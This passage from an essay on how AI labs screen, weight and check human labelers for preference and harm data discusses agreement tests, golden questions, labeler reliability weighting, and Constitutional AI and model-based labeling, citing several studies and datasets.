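The direction of the change matters more, because removing the less consistent raters makes the verdicts stricter. The consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Part of this gap may come from the formula, which treats low variance within a theme as consistency. Someone who rates every prompt about drugs at 90 counts as very consistent, while the screening may remove someone who reads carefully and scores a question about drug policy differently from a request for a drug recipe. Asking the identical question twice avoids this problem, but PluriHarms has no such repeats.

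Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a lab can't avoid it by hiring from particular groups. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### People who think like the researchers

The usual objection to screening labelers by agreement with researchers is that it selects people who see the world as the researchers do. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement, warns that experts with similar backgrounds can agree closely while reinforcing one another's biases. In text simplification, according to the review *The Consensus Trap* (2026), academic and clinical experts frequently overestimate how much people with intellectual disabilities will understand, so labelers who agreed with the experts would make the same mistake. The review also objects to cleaning data after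 collection, because the deleted answers can come disproportionately from groups that were already underrepresented.

In PluriHarms, people with more experience of online toxicity rated prompts as more harmful, and more educated, male or liberal raters rated them as less harmful. OpenAI's mostly university-educated labelers may therefore have been a little more tolerant than the public. But raters' traits and combinations of traits explained only about 7% of the variation in ratings, compared with 27% for the content of the prompts.

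Other datasets show how much disagreement a strict screening test could remove. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by several labelers. According to *Diverging Preferences*, labelers disagreed about which answer was better on about 39% of them, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. A lab that screened labelers on pairs like these would mostly be testing their taste.

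But careless work also looks like disagreement. The 276 untested MTurk workers agreed barely more than chance would predict on whether two summaries contained the same information, which is a fairly factual question. Anyone who took their scores as sincere would have to conclude that people hold wildly different views on it. And if three people had scored that greeting 10, 50 and 100, a researcher could easily have recorded the scores as three opinions.

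Another group of crowdworkers did badly on a test that didn't depend on their opinions. For *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), 60 MTurk workers estimated how likely people were to prefer X to Y, and also Y to X. The two estimates should add up to 100%, but they came close only after the researchers removed workers with a poor grasp of probability, which left 29.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, suggest a way to test effort and leave taste alone. In one of their models, a labeler pays attention to a share θ of the questions and answers the rest by coin flip. If a share p of attentive people prefer answer A, this labeler picks A with probability

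θp + (1 − θ)/2

If a fully attentive labeler would pick A 95% of the time, one who pays attention half the time picks it 72.5% of the time. If the attentive labeler would pick A only half the time, both pick it at the same rate, so their answers can't be used to measure effort. Test questions should therefore have a near-certain answer, and they should look like normal work so that labelers can't spot them. In experiments on the recruiting site Prolific, such questions measured people's effort better than the usual attention checks.

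This answers much of the objection, because Yasmin would pass. But the hidden questions Scale AI used in 2019 also had near-certain answers, and freelancers learned to pass them by picking the longest text. Someone also has to decide which answers are certain. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to help choose the questions, so the model's biases could affect the test.

A lab can also keep every labeler but give less weight to those who seem unreliable. *RE-PO* (2025) does this by estimating the reliability of each of MultiPref's 227 labelers during training. This weighting improved the trained models. But the estimates depend on how well a person's choices fit the pattern in the data, so a careful labeler with unusual tastes can lose influence too.

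### What later projects did

Agreement tests spread beyond OpenAI. Meta required labelers for its Llama 2 chat models, released in July 2023, to match its own team at least 80% of the time in some of its entry tests. A month later another Meta project, *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), described a similar test for MTurk workers who compared model outputs. Four researchers picked ten comparisons that required careful reading but on which they all agreed. Workers needed more than 85% agreement with the researchers, who also read the workers' written reasons and rejected incoherent ones.

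Choosing comparisons that all four researchers agreed on probably removed many matters of taste. But with only ten questions, a worker who agreed with the researchers 90% of the time in the long run would still fail about one time in four. The same project dropped the "master" qualification, which Anthropic had relied on for its MTurk workers, because masters cost more and their work was not significantly better.

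Other projects checked labelers' work instead of screening them at hiring. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), a data-labeling company recruited the crowdworkers and checked each batch before the researchers checked it again. The crowdworkers had trouble judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so the researchers wrote two guides to bring the crowdworkers' understanding closer to their own.

*Cheems* (2025), a Chinese preference project, employed 29 professional labelers with degrees. Two of them judged each prompt independently and had to reach 90% agreement. They settled differences by discussion, using the guidelines rather than personal judgment, and passed unresolved cases up a chain that ended with the algorithm developers. The procedure produces consistent labels, but the final agreement is weak evidence of what the two labelers first thought.

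Guidelines may partly replace screening. In an experiment for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), labelers who saw only the conversation and two answers improved a reward model by 0.4 points. When they also had guidelines and a description of what a good answer needed, the gain was 1.1 points. The evidence is thin, because each method used a different subset of the data and the subsets themselves could differ by up to 0.6 points.

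*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) went furthest in trusting labelers' own judgment. Its dataset has comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers trained them in the task but told them to follow their own opinion instead of an external standard. Half the participants made 67 comparisons or fewer, so the data depends much less on a few prolific workers than Anthropic's did.

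In December 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares answers for harmlessness using a list of written principles. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Anthropic no longer had to select crowdworkers to label harmlessness, but its researchers had to write the principles. This gave them back control over the definition of harmlessness, which Anthropic had mostly left to crowdworkers eight months earlier.

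One argument for this approach is that a model can reread the rules every time. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared how three people and three models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, labeled 392 conversations using the same detailed written definitions. The people sometimes put a conversation in a neighboring category, or flagged a death threat that had no identifiable target without working through the rules. Retraining them after each revision of the definitions would be expensive, whereas a model can read the new version.

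The models' measured advantage in agreement was small, at least for harassment. The people were not unanimous on 43.4 conversations per thousand (about 17 of the 392), and the models on 37.9 (about 15). Models can also agree because they make the same mistake.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since published less about the people who label their data. In its GPT-4 report of March 2023, OpenAI withheld the details of how it had built its training data. Anthropic said in its May 2025 system card for Claude 4 that it hires workers through data-labeling platforms to choose between answers. It also set out its expectations on fair pay, but didn't describe how workers qualify. Shen and colleagues had complained in 2024 that reports on leading models stressed the quality of preference data but gave few or no details about it.
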